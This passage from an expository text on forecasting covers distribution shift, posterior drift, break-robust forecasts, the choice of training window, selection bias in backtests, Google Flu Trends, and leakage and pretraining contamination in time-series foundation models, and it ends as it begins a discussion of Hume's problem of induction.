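Covariate shift does no harm if the model correctly relates inputs to outcome for the new inputs as well as the old ones, but few models do. Suppose the outcome is the square of the input, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we fit a straight line. The best line is the input minus one sixth, with a typical error of about 0.07. If the input later reaches 2, the true value is 4 and the line gives 1.83, an error about thirty times as large.

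This risk remains even with long records. In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a river basin described by six quantities, such as rainfall, temperature and soil moisture, each divided into ten ranges. That makes a million combinations, and 40 years of daily data can cover at most 1.5% of them. This figure exaggerates the problem, since many combinations never occur in nature, but a changing climate can produce combinations missing from the record.

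Models that fit their training data exactly face a further risk, because benign overfitting stays benign only while the inputs keep roughly the distribution they had in training. In the earlier example, a regression with 12,005 features fitted the noise in its training data using 12,000 features that hardly varied. The squared weights on those features add up to about 10 times the noise variance. Each of the features has a variance of only 0.001, so the memorised noise adds only about 0.01 times the noise variance to the error. If their variance later rose to 1, matching that of the five strong features, the same weights would add about 10 times the noise variance. An ordinary regression on the five strong features alone would keep its old error.

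### The regression formula with drift

In *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, Guillaume Coqueret and Martial Laguerre extend the double-descent formula of Hastie and colleagues to coefficients that change after training. As before, $c$ is the number of parameters per observation, $s^2$ is the noise variance, and the features are uncorrelated with variance 1. Let $d^2$ be the squared change in the coefficients, summed over all of them, and let $b^2$ be the squared signal after the change. If the model includes every relevant feature,

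$$
\text{excess error} =
\begin{cases}
s^2\,\dfrac{c}{1-c} + d^2 & \text{if } c<1,\\[2ex]
\dfrac{s^2}{c-1} + \dfrac{d^2}{c} + \left(1-\dfrac1c\right) b^2 & \text{if } c>1.
\end{cases}
$$

The table assumes $s^2 = 1$ and a squared signal of 4 before the change. It compares a small model ($c = 0.5$), a large one ($c = 4$) and a forecast of zero.

| Change in the coefficients | $d^2$ | $b^2$ | Small model | Large model | Always zero |
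|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 3.33 | 4 |
| All halve | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Same total signal, new mix | 4 | 4 | 5.00 | 4.33 | 4 |
| All change sign | 16 | 4 | 17.00 | 7.33 | 4 |

In the third row, drift adds 4 to the small model's error but only 1 to the large model's, because the large model had learned less of the original signal. With four parameters per observation, the minimum-norm solution captures a quarter of the squared signal, so only a quarter of the outdated signal gets into its forecasts. In each of the three rows with a change, the large model has a lower error than the small one, but a forecast of zero has a lower error than both.

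The small model could have had the same protection without extra parameters. If we multiply its fitted coefficients by 0.4, its error in the third row falls from 5 to 3.2, which is lower than any figure in that row, but its error if nothing changes rises from 1 to 1.6. To decide whether to shrink the coefficients, a forecaster has to guess how large $d^2$ will be. The training data depend only on the old coefficients, so in-sample error, validation error from the same period and effective dimension are identical in all four rows.

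Coqueret and Laguerre show that when an investor uses the forecasts to time the market, the expected return is proportional to how well the new coefficients line up with the old ones. In the third row, the expected return falls by half but stays positive, although the squared error is worse than that of predicting zero. The expected return would be zero if the new coefficients were unrelated to the old ones, and negative if they all changed sign.

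They also find that, when the signal is weak, drift lowers the Sharpe ratio most for models with more parameters than observations, even though it adds less to their squared error than to that of other models. This is probably because shrinking every position by the same factor leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged, so the shrinkage that limits the squared error does not limit the fall in the Sharpe ratio.

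### Fifteen-year periods in the stock market

Coqueret and Laguerre also repeated the market-timing strategy of Kelly and colleagues, with 600 random features and 12 months of training data, and calculated its average return in each of six 15-year periods. They used a mild penalty and the original bandwidth of 2, the number that multiplies the mixed predictors inside the sine and cosine. The strategy earned an average of 7.24% a month in 2005–2019 but only 0.52% in 1975–1989.

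Both figures come from very large positions. Coqueret and Laguerre estimate that the strategy's volatility exceeds 100% a year. At 120% a year, the average monthly return over 15 years has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. The gap of 6.7 points between the periods is then less than two standard errors of the difference between two such averages, so chance could explain much of it.

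The choice of bandwidth shows more clearly the risk of relying on past performance. An investor looking back in 1974 over the previous 15 years would probably have chosen a bandwidth of 1 and hoped for about 5% a month, but would then have earned less than 1%. Over the whole sample, choosing each period's bandwidth from the period before returned 6.51% a month, compared with 13.12% for the best choice in hindsight. With a strong penalty, choosing from the period before earned 5.75%, less than the 6.40% from a plain ridge regression on the 15 original predictors.

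It is less certain that posterior drift caused these disappointments. Coqueret and Laguerre regressed returns on the original predictors in rolling windows of 180 months and looked for breaks in the estimated coefficients. The clearest break was in December 1982, and the next clearest were in November 1963 and January 2002. But neighbouring windows share 179 months, so the estimates would wander slowly even if the true coefficients were constant, and in a search for breaks that wandering can be mistaken for a change of regime.

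They also simulated a market without drift by generating returns from the fitted coefficients, and the strategy earned far more. But those returns also contain no separate noise, which makes them easier to predict regardless of drift. The gain therefore overstates how much drift reduces the strategy's earnings.

### Shifts in the long-run mean

Economists have worked for much longer on forecasts that fail after a change. Hendry and Clements (1998) argue that when a model's parameters are not constant, its fit to the past may be a poor guide to how well it forecasts. They use the term forecast failure for forecasts that turn out significantly worse than the forecaster had reason to expect. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, trace most such failures to shifts in the long-run mean of a series.

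Suppose the shop's monthly sales vary around 100, and a deviation from that level halves each month on average. The best forecast is then halfway between the latest value and 100. After the competitor opens, sales settle around 80, but the model still forecasts halfway between the latest value and 100, which is 90 on average. Its forecasts are therefore too high by an average of 10 until someone changes the model.

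Other changes bias forecasts less. If the effect of the weather on sales changed but average sales did not, the model's forecasts would be too high in some months and too low in others. The errors would be larger than before but would average out to zero. Castle and colleagues show that leaving out a relevant variable does not cause forecast failure either, as long as the process stays the same. The model forecasts less accurately than it would with the variable included, but about as accurately as its past fit would lead us to expect.

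The formula with drift assumes that features and outcomes have a mean of zero, so it covers only the milder type of change. If the outcome's mean shifts by $m$, the squared error rises by $m^2$ at every model size. Extra parameters do not reduce this added error, because the shrinkage in a large model applies to its features, not to the missing constant.

A remedy is to add the model's latest error to its next forecast. For the shop, where $y_t$ is this month's sales, the forecast becomes

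$$100 + 0.5\,(y_t - 100) + \text{latest error} = y_t + 0.5\,(y_t - y_{t-1}).$$

The old mean of 100 has dropped out, so the forecast cannot drift back towards it. The new rule is misspecified for the process before the break, and it pays for that in quiet times. Each forecast now carries the noise of the latest month as well as that of the month to come, which doubles the squared error. If the monthly noise has a standard deviation of 5, the expected squared errors are:

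| | Original model | With the latest error added |
|---|---|---|
| Before the competitor opens | 25 | 50 |
| From the second month after | 125 | 50 |

In the first month after the break, both rules miss the fall by the same amount on average. After that, the adaptive rule does better if the monthly bias, here 10, exceeds the standard deviation of the noise.

Castle and colleagues tested this on UK economic growth from 2008 to 2011, using models fitted to data from 1958 to 2007. One was a vector autoregression, which predicts growth, inflation and the interest rate from their own recent values. Its typical error for annual growth was 2.04 percentage points, compared with 1.14 for a differenced version with the same estimated coefficients, which works like the corrected rule above. For a simpler model that used only past growth, adding the latest error to the forecast cut the typical error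 from 1.65 points to 0.98. The unmodified models had fitted the earlier decades best.

Unemployment gave the opposite result. UK output fell by about 6% in 2008–2009, but the unemployment rate rose only from 5.5% to 8%, and its long-run mean did not shift. The best vector autoregression had a typical error of 0.79 points for 2009–2014, compared with 1.13 for its differenced version, though this comparison covers only six annual forecasts. In 1944–1949 and 1975–1980, when the mean did shift, adaptive rules forecast more accurately.

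Adaptive rules also react to false alarms. A single unusual observation may be the start of a break or just a measurement error, and the two call for opposite corrections. Data from the next few periods usually show which it was, but by then the forecaster has already made several forecasts.

An LSTM trained on one series with a stable mean can fail in the same way as the shop's model. The old mean is stored in the LSTM's weights, and new observations update its state but not its weights. Training on month-to-month changes removes the old level, but the forecasts can still be biased if the average rate of growth shifts. Simple exponential smoothing adjusts its estimate of the level after every error, so it is relatively robust to a shift in the mean. This may be one reason it does well in forecasting competitions.

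### How much of the past to keep

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that discarding the data from before a break is often a mistake. Old data bias the estimates towards the old relation, but they also make the estimates less noisy, and the reduction in noise can outweigh the bias.

They give an exact formula for a regression with one normally distributed feature. Suppose the feature and the noise both have variance 1, and the coefficient changed 12 months ago. These are the excess squared errors for three training windows:

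| Size of the change | 12 months since the break | Plus 12 months before it | Plus 108 months before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.82 |

After a small change, forecasts based on all ten years of data are better than those based on only the latest 12 months, but after a large change, including the old data makes forecasts much worse. Pesaran and Timmermann also find that a forecaster should keep more old data when the change is recent and when the noise is greater after the change than before it.

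Models with many parameters need old data more, because a few months of data after a break cannot determine many coefficients. Shortening the window can even move an unpenalised model towards its interpolation threshold. In the earlier regression with uncorrelated features, now with 60 parameters, $s^2 = 1$ and $b^2 = 4$, a model fitted to 120 months from before a change with $d^2 = 4$ has an excess error of 5. Fitted to 66 months from after the change, it has an excess error of 10, because it now has 0.91 parameters per observation. With 30 months from after the change, the excess error is 3. A penalty would smooth out this pattern, but without one, dropping outdated data can make forecasts worse.

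In practice, nobody knows exactly when a break happened or how large it was. Pesaran and Timmermann compared several ways to choose the window in simulations with 100 to 200 observations. When the break was large, a standard test usually located it well, and using only the data after the estimated date gave good forecasts. Small breaks were harder to find. With a small break after observation 25 of 100, some methods kept 87 observations on average, although only 75 came from after the break. For small breaks, it was better to fit the model on many different windows and average the forecasts, without estimating a date.

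A method that estimated the size of the break and used it to calculate the best window generally did slightly worse than dropping the old data. The calculation is right in theory, but it needs the coefficients after the break, which the forecaster has too little data to estimate. When there was no break, using all the data was best, and the methods that did not estimate a break date did at most 2% or 3% worse.

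### Choosing the window and the model together

Flexible models need longer windows, so the choices of model and window depend on each other. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bounds a model's excess error, up to constants, by the sum of three terms: the error of the best model in the class, the uncertainty from limited data, and the largest difference between today's process and the process at any earlier time in the window. A richer class lowers the first term and raises the second. A longer window lowers the second but usually raises the third.

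One of their examples has a single observation per period and a relation that is a straight line plus a small wave. The slope of the line changes by $\eta$ each period. For a linear model with a window of $k$ periods, the last two terms are roughly $1/k + k\eta$. For a flexible model that can also fit the wave, they are roughly $k^{-2/3} + k\eta$. We can find the best window for each by minimising these sums, leaving out constants:

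| Change per period, $\eta$ | Linear: best window | Linear: error | Flexible: best window | Flexible: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.020 + missed wave | about 200 | 0.049 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.002 + missed wave | about 3,100 | 0.008 |

With the faster drift, the flexible model is worth using only if missing the wave adds more than about 0.03 to the error. With the slower drift, the threshold is about 0.006. Capponi and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid the third term in the worst case. For any method and any limit on how much the past may differ from the present, some process within that limit will cause an error of the same order as the limit.

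The best combination of model and training window depends on a rate of change that nobody observes, so an algorithm called ATOMS chooses it from recent performance. Each month, ATOMS trains linear models and random forests on windows of several lengths, holding back a fifth of the trading days in every month for validation. It then selects a model through a tournament. In each round, it picks one model at random and compares it with each of the others. The models that beat it go on to the next round, and if none beat it, the algorithm selects it.

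ATOMS selects a stretch of validation history separately for each comparison between two models. Suppose model A beats model B by 0.5 over the last 12 months, with a margin of uncertainty of 0.3, but loses by 0.3 over the last 60 months, with a margin of 0.1. The results differ by 0.8, which is 0.4 more than the sum of their margins. The method treats this excess as evidence that the older data are out of date and adds it to the 60-month margin, raising it to 0.5. The 12-month margin of 0.3 is now the smaller one, so ATOMS uses the last 12 months and chooses model A. If the results had differed by no more than the sum of their margins, it would have used the longer, less noisy record.

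Capponi and colleagues tested ATOMS on the returns of 17 US industries from 1990 to 2016. The scores below are the share of squared returns that the forecasts explain, so a forecast of zero would score 0. The fixed-history rows are for methods that choose from the same candidate models but validate them on a fixed length of history.

| | Whole period | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–2009 recession |
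|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMS | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| 32 months of history | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| All history | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |

Over the whole period, ATOMS scored 14% higher than the best fixed history. Its squared error was only about 0.6% lower, although the monthly Sharpe ratio of a portfolio based on the forecasts rose from 0.30 to 0.33. Its advantage was clearest in the 1990 recession, but that result covers only five months, and the 17 industries tend to move together.

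The table is also evidence against using only recent data in a crisis. The shortest history was the best fixed choice in 1990 but the worst in the other two recessions. Capponi and colleagues suggest that crisis months are too volatile for a short comparison to be reliable, and that a longer history may include an earlier crisis that is more like the current one than the calm months just before it are.

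A complex model can be a poor choice at such times. In an earlier comparison on the same industries, a linear model trained on 64 months of data beat a random forest trained on all available data in more than half of the industries during each of the three recessions. The comparison included no recurrent networks, but the same trade-off applies to an LSTM that needs decades of data to train.

### Streamflow networks in a warmer climate

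Hydrologists have run some of the most direct tests of recurrent networks under changed conditions. Wi and Steinschneider (2024, *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*) trained an LSTM on rivers in the Great Lakes basin and compared it with three process models, which calculate snow, soil moisture and evaporation explicitly. The LSTM predicted historical flows clearly better than any of the process models. Wi and Steinschneider then raised all temperatures by 4 °C and left rainfall unchanged.

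Warmer air evaporates more water, so flows should fall. When Wi and Steinschneider calculated the demand for evaporation from the energy available at the surface, the process models predicted that average flow would fall by 6% to 9%. The LSTM, given the same inputs, predicted a fall of 20%. In the historical record, warm periods are usually also sunny, so temperature is a good proxy for the energy that drives evaporation, and the LSTM had learned to rely on it. The proxy failed in the warming scenario because temperature rose much more than energy did. No test on the historical record could have revealed this, because temperature and energy had moved together there.

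More varied training data helped only partly. Wi and Steinschneider (2022) found in *Assessing the Physical Realism of Deep Learning Hydrologic Model Projections* that a network trained on more than 500 US river basins responded to warming more realistically than one trained on 15 basins in California. The California network often predicted more water in a warmer climate. But in the later Great Lakes study, the national network predicted a 25% drop in average flow, which was in the right direction but badly wrong in size.

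Changing the network's structure worked better. One LSTM variant conserves water and ties evaporation to the calculated demand. Its response to warming depended on how the researchers calculated that demand, much as the process models' responses did. It still predicted historical flows better than those models.

The ordinary LSTM did better in a Swiss study. In *Assessing the stability of LSTM runoff projections in Switzerland under climate scenarios*, Courvoisier, Kraft and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 96 river basins and ran it to the end of the century under 14 high-emission climate projections. Its average flows and trends closely matched those of a process model, including wetter winters and drier summers. The two models differed most in high mountain basins with glaciers, and the LSTM predicted lower flood peaks than the process model, as expected from the ceiling on its output.

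None of these studies can check its projections against actual outcomes, so they measure how closely models agree rather than how accurate they are. Process models can also disagree with a network for reasons that are hard to judge. Courvoisier and colleagues cite a study of a South Korean river in which an LSTM projected a 13% fall in runoff under high emissions and a process model projected an 18% rise.

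Predictions for unusual past conditions can be checked against what happened, and the results are mixed. In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, LSTMs stayed relatively accurate on rare floods compared with two traditional models. Courvoisier and colleagues describe another Swiss study in which an LSTM became less accurate in wet or dry regimes missing from its training data. Its accuracy recovered to the level of simple process models once the training data covered a wider range of climates.

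HydroTuring tests whether models obey physical rules, so it doesn't need future observations. In one of its 37 tests, the air warms by 3 °C while rainfall stays the same, and the model's runoff must fall by at least 10% of the increase in evaporative demand. Only 11 of the tests could run on a pre-trained LSTM for flood forecasting, because the others need outputs besides runoff. The LSTM failed 6 of those 11.

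Replacing a network with a process model does not guarantee better behaviour. The 22 process models passed 76% of the tests that applied to them, and the seven AI-based models passed 74%. The second figure is weak evidence about LSTMs, since five of the seven are versions of one network designed to conserve water. Li and colleagues also show that a good fit can be badly misleading in a traditional model. They calibrated a simple process model with a hidden loss of 15% of its incoming water, and it still reached a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.93 on the flow record, against 0.97 for a version that loses none.

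## How selection makes a past record look better than it is

A good record can mislead even if the process never changes. Forecasters usually choose a model because its record is good, and that record reflects both skill and luck. The luck does not carry over to new data, so the chosen model tends to do worse than its record suggests. In the error identity, this shortfall is part of the generalisation gap, provided we count the data used to choose the model as data used to fit it.

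### Three kinds of record

In-sample fit is the weakest evidence of forecasting ability, because training directly lowers the in-sample error. A backtest simulates how a forecasting method would have performed on past data. With rolling-origin evaluation, each simulated forecast uses only earlier observations, which makes a backtest much stronger evidence than a close fit. But the forecaster already knows the outcomes, and after a poor result can change the inputs, the network or the test period and run the backtest again. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, note that financial analysts rarely report how many versions they tried.

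Forecasts issued before the outcome provide the strongest record, because nobody can adjust them afterwards. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers who presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on new data six months later. The M6 forecasting competition also judged entries on future prices of financial assets, as Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*. Selection can still distort this kind of record, for example when a thousand people issue forecasts and we hear only about the most accurate.

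### The best of 100 strategies with no skill

Suppose someone backtests 100 independent trading strategies on five years of data, and none has any skill, so each has a true annual Sharpe ratio of zero. The measured ratios vary around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest measured ratio will on average be about $2.5 \times 0.45 = 1.1$. That is more than twice the ratio of 0.50 from holding the US stock market between 1930 and 2020.

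For $N$ independent strategies and $y$ years of data, Bailey and colleagues give the approximation

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best}] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{y}}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right] < \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{y}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations and $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. These are the expected Sharpe ratios of the best strategy:

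| Strategies tried | 1 year of data | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

A longer backtest helps, but a computer can easily run enough trials to cancel the benefit. A million trials on 20 years of data produce about the same spurious Sharpe ratio as 100 trials on five years. With five years of data, about 45 trials are enough for the expected best ratio to reach 1.

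Real candidate strategies usually resemble each other, which reduces the effect. If every pair has a correlation of 0.8, the expected best result among 100 strategies over five years falls from 1.1 to 0.5.

Selection also helps when the candidates differ in skill. Suppose their true Sharpe ratios vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. The best five-year Sharpe ratio among 100 candidates then averages about 1.35, while the true ratio of the strategy that produced it averages about 0.42. Choosing that strategy is much better than choosing at random, but its recorded ratio is, on average, more than three times its true ratio.

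A standard significance test does not solve the problem, because it assumes a single trial. A Sharpe ratio of 1.1 over five years has a t-statistic of about 2.5. A strategy with no skill would produce a result at least that extreme, in either direction, about 1.4% of the time, so we should expect one or two among 100 such strategies. *Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2013) proposes a way to discount a reported Sharpe ratio for the number of tests behind it. Almost any such correction would reduce a Sharpe ratio of 1.1 to zero if it were the best of 100, but the correction requires an honest count of the trials.

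Combining several selected inputs makes the effective number of trials grow much faster. Novy-Marx (2015), in *Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals*, ranked US stocks by random numbers and tested the strategies on real returns from 1993 to 2014. Flipping the signs of the losing signals and combining five signals with t-statistics of about 1 each gave an average combined t-statistic of almost 2.2. Combining the best $k$ of $n$ signals creates almost as much bias as choosing the single best of $n^k$. Using the best three of 20 is therefore nearly as misleading as using the best one of 8,000. That combination needs a t-statistic of almost 5, instead of the usual 2, to count as significant.

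### Tuning a network on one validation period

A forecaster who tries five network widths with ten random seeds each has 50 candidates. Checking the validation error after every epoch adds many possible stopping times. Keeping the network with the lowest validation error is the same operation as keeping the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio.

Suppose all 50 networks are equally good, with an expected squared error of 1, and the validation period is 24 months. If the monthly errors are independent and normally distributed, each network's average squared error over the period has a standard deviation of about 0.29. These averages are highly correlated because the networks forecast the same months. Even if the correlation is 0.9, the lowest of the 50 will be about 0.8 on average. The chosen network's squared error therefore appears about 20% lower than it really is.

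Selection biases the reported error, but validation data is still useful for choosing a model. In *Sliding simulation*, Makridakis (1990) chose a forecasting method for each horizon by its out-of-sample accuracy instead of its in-sample fit. On 111 series from the M1 competition, this beat the competition's best method by a large margin.

Researchers can also select the test data. Meyer and colleagues cite a comparison of forecasting models in which 46% of the models could have looked like the best available on four carefully picked test datasets. Deep-learning models were more sensitive to this choice than classical ones.

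### Close fits and later forecasts

*Sampling Distributions of Post-Sample Forecasting Errors* (Makridakis and Winkler, 1989) found that models' errors on the data they were fitted to differed considerably from their errors on later data. The study drew on the M1 competition, in which 21 methods forecast up to 1,001 economic series (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983, *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*).

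In *Forecasting accuracy and system complexity*, Makridakis (1995) reports correlations between fit and later accuracy from this study and an earlier one. They were around 0.2 for the first three periods ahead, about 0.1 by the fifth and zero by the twelfth. A correlation of 0.2 means the fit explained only 4% of the variation in later accuracy.

The models' prediction intervals were also too narrow. Makridakis reports that 17% of outcomes fell outside the 95% intervals one period ahead and 26% six periods ahead, when only 5% should have. If the errors were normally distributed, their true standard deviation was about 1.4 times the models' estimate one period ahead and 1.7 times six periods ahead.

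These figures do not distinguish the effect of selection from that of a change in the process. Makridakis mainly blames patterns that did not last, and such a change would lower the correlation even without selection. The correlation would also be low if most of the methods fitted the data about equally well. The competition dates from 1982 and tested mostly simple methods, so its results provide little evidence about how closely fit and later accuracy are related for a large LSTM.

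### Trading strategies after their launch

Quantopian was an online platform where users wrote and backtested trading strategies. In 2016 Thomas Wiecki and colleagues compared the backtests of 888 strategies with at least six months of later results. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the later Sharpe ratio. The gap between backtested and later performance was larger for strategies that their designers had backtested more often, as we would expect if selection had inflated the backtests.

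The 2.5% figure is less bad than it sounds, because six months is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio precisely. Over that period, luck alone gives the ratio a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even perfect knowledge of them would explain only about 11% of the variation in six-month ratios. An unbiased five-year backtest would explain about 6%. The result is good evidence that the backtests predicted poorly, but not that they contained no information.

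Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez studied longer records, from 215 strategies that investment banks had developed and sold. They selected these from about 3,000 because they had enough data, according to *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). The backtests covered 10.7 years on average and the live periods 4.6 years. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio fell by 73% from the backtest to the live period, according to a summary of the study by the investment firm Alpha Architect. Only 18 of the 215 did at least as well live as in the backtest. We would expect about half to do so if the backtests were unbiased and markets had not changed.

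LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports median ratios of 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 afterwards. Selection alone could produce this gap. If every version of a strategy had a true ratio of 0.31, the best of about 300 independent versions would show a ratio of about 1.20 over 10.7 years. A computer can try 300 versions in minutes, but reaching 1.20 would probably take many more because versions of one strategy are rarely independent.

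The most complex strategies lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest ones. This fits Novy-Marx's result, since a complex strategy has more parts for its designer to choose. But a complex strategy may also depend on more market relationships, any of which can change.

The live periods are too short to judge individual strategies. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 0.47 over 4.6 years, and about 1.5 over the shortest live period of just over five months. A median across 215 strategies is less noisy, but the live periods all fell between 2005 and 2015, so a few bad years could have hurt many strategies at once.

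Banks also choose when to launch a strategy, which is another form of selection. Among 1,726 strategies from ten institutions, performance deteriorated most in those launched after an unusually strong run for their type of strategy. That run was real but reflected market conditions before the launch. Testing fewer versions of the strategy would not have prevented this form of selection.

### Google Flu Trends

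Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. It aimed to match figures that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes about two weeks late. Its developers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points and used 45 of those that matched best.

If the 1,152 data points were independent, the best of 50 million unrelated search terms would have a correlation of about 0.17 with the flu figures. But flu is seasonal and the data covered only a few winters, so the points were not independent. If they held as much information as ten independent points, the best correlation by chance would be above 0.95. The developers did find terms about high-school basketball, also a winter activity, and removed them by hand. They could not do the same for coincidental matches that looked plausibly related to flu.

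In 2009 a new strain of flu spread outside the normal season, and Google Flu Trends missed it completely. This failure is consistent with selection, because a model that partly detects winter should miss an epidemic that starts in spring. The developers revised the model later that year.

The revised model then erred in the other direction, overestimating flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In the 2012–13 season, its estimates reached more than double the CDC's. Its average error over the test period was 0.486 percentage points, compared with 0.311 for a simple model that used the season and the CDC's earlier figures, and 0.232 for a combination of the two models. The search data were therefore still useful, although the revised model used them poorly.

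Selection probably does not explain most of these overestimates. In June 2011 Google began to suggest additional searches, and in February 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could have increased flu-related searches without any increase in flu, which would be an example of posterior drift. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold closely tracked the model's errors. News coverage may have added to the overestimates in the 2012–13 season, but it does not explain errors that lasted more than two years.

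Google never published the 45 search terms, so outsiders cannot check which were coincidences and which were affected by the changes to the search engine. They therefore cannot tell precisely how much each problem contributed to the failure.

### Information from the future

Leakage occurs when a backtest uses information that the forecaster would not have had at the time. Unlike luck, a leak improves the score every time the test is repeated, so correcting for the number of trials does not remove the improvement. Selection makes leakage more dangerous because a forecaster who keeps the model with the lowest error will tend to keep one that benefits from a leak.

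Some input features leak future data. Suppose a forecaster smooths monthly sales by averaging each month with the month before and the month after. The smoothed value for March then includes April's sales. A model that also has the raw figures for February and March can multiply the average by three, subtract those two months and recover April exactly. Revised economic statistics cause a subtler leak, since a backtest for 2015 may use figures that the statistical agency corrected in 2016.

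Scaling is another common way for information from the test period to leak into training. Neural networks train better when their inputs lie in a fixed range, so forecasters often rescale a series to run from 0 to 1. Suppose sales rise steadily from 100 to 220 over 120 months and the last 24 months are the test set. If forecasters scale with the minimum and maximum of the full series, the training data end at 0.8 and the later rise fits below 1. If they scale with the training data alone, the training data end at 1 and the test data reach 1.25. A network whose output cannot exceed 1 could match the test values under the first scaling but not the second. Only the second resembles actual use, because the future maximum is unknown when a forecast is made.

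### Test series in the pretraining data

This problem is harder with pretrained forecasters, because developers train them on millions of public series and benchmarks draw on the same archives. Meyer and colleagues traced how 22 models used 401 datasets and found that only 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data. Developers trained some models on a set of Australian electricity records and used the same set to test zero-shot forecasting in others.

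Such overlaps are hard to find because archives rename and rescale their data. One dataset in a popular archive contains a subset of those electricity records, with the values divided by 1,000. TiRex's developers left out a solar-power dataset as a precaution, and noted that it was hard to check whether versions in different archives were identical.

The overlap varies widely between models. *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the documented training sources of six models with 137 datasets. It classed 14% of the datasets as leaked for TiRex and for Chronos, 9% for TimesFM 2.0, 85% for Moirai 2 and 96% for the first Moirai. The 137 include datasets that GIFT-Eval's creators published specifically for pretraining, which makes the high figures less alarming. Even so, a test on one of the 137 datasets can be fair for one model and not for another.

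A model can also benefit from data from the test period without seeing the test series. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment with public-transport records from Madrid in which the researchers kept the metro series out of training. The average error for the metro was 248 when the bus, road and train series in the training data ran on into the test period, and 439 when they stopped before it. The error was lower because the other series contained information about what happened in the city on those days.

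The effect was smaller when related series made up little of the training data. Meyer and colleagues trained a small Transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and tested it on the S&P 500 during the crash of early 2020. Extending the training data for those indices through 2020 reduced the average error up to 1 May from about 217 to 190, with an improvement in eight of ten runs. It made almost no difference after 1 May.

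Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, tried to measure how much a released model gains from being tested on data it was trained on. They compared daily rainfall forecasts for US gauges in Chronos's training files with forecasts for neighbouring gauges that are not in those files. The Chronos models did slightly worse on the gauges they had trained on. Five models from other families also did worse on those gauges, which their published training sources do not list, so rainfall there was probably harder to predict. After adjusting for this, Yang and colleagues estimate that training on a gauge's record lowered the Chronos models' loss by at most 5% to 6%.

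Chronos probably gained little because each day of these records appeared only about once in its training data. Yang and colleagues added exact copies of rainfall records to the data for further training. Most of the models they tested forecast those records measurably better only after 8 to 80 exposures, and Moirai showed no effect even after 320. TimesFM also improved on series that only resembled the test series, so removing exact duplicates may not be enough for that model.

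The upper limit of 5% to 6% applies to one family of models and one kind of data. The study could also reliably detect only a benefit of 11.5% or more. Larger effects are possible elsewhere. Meyer and colleagues cite cases in which overlap between training and test data improved scores by more than 50%.

The most direct remedy is to test models only on data recorded after their training data end. Meyer and colleagues recommend this, and *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) presents a benchmark that researchers can keep updating with new data. However, Yang and colleagues found that recent rainfall was easier to forecast than older rainfall. This difference was about twice as large as the one between gauges inside and outside the training data. So although new data allow a fair comparison between models, a change in one model's score from old data to new does not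 measure how much leakage had helped it.

Another option is to test models on private data, as *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues, 2025) did with two years of daily electricity use from a single home. A small network with fewer than 50,000 parameters, trained from scratch, had an average error of 4.28, against 4.49 for a fine-tuned TimesFM with about 500 million. TiRex had an error of 3.78 without fine-tuning, at the same input length and horizon but possibly not on exactly the same test windows. Results from one household cannot show which kind of model is better, but because the data were private, none of these scores could have come from memorising the test series.

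## Arguments for and against trusting past accuracy

Suppose a forecaster chose a model before the test period began, no future data leaked into the forecasts, and ten years of rolling-origin forecasts had an average squared error of 1. Trusting this record means expecting an average squared error of about 1 next year as well. Several well-known arguments for and against doing so differ in which models and kinds of series they apply to.

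### The problem of induction

The most general argument against trust comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who published it in 1739. Applied to forecasting, it goes like this:

1. A record describes only the past.
2. We can describe, without contradiction, a world that matches the record until today and departs from it tomorrow. The record therefore does not entail its own continuation.
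3. Anyone who expects it to continue has to assume that the future will resemble the past.
4. The evidence for that assumption is that it has held before, and this counts as evidence only if we already accept the assumption.

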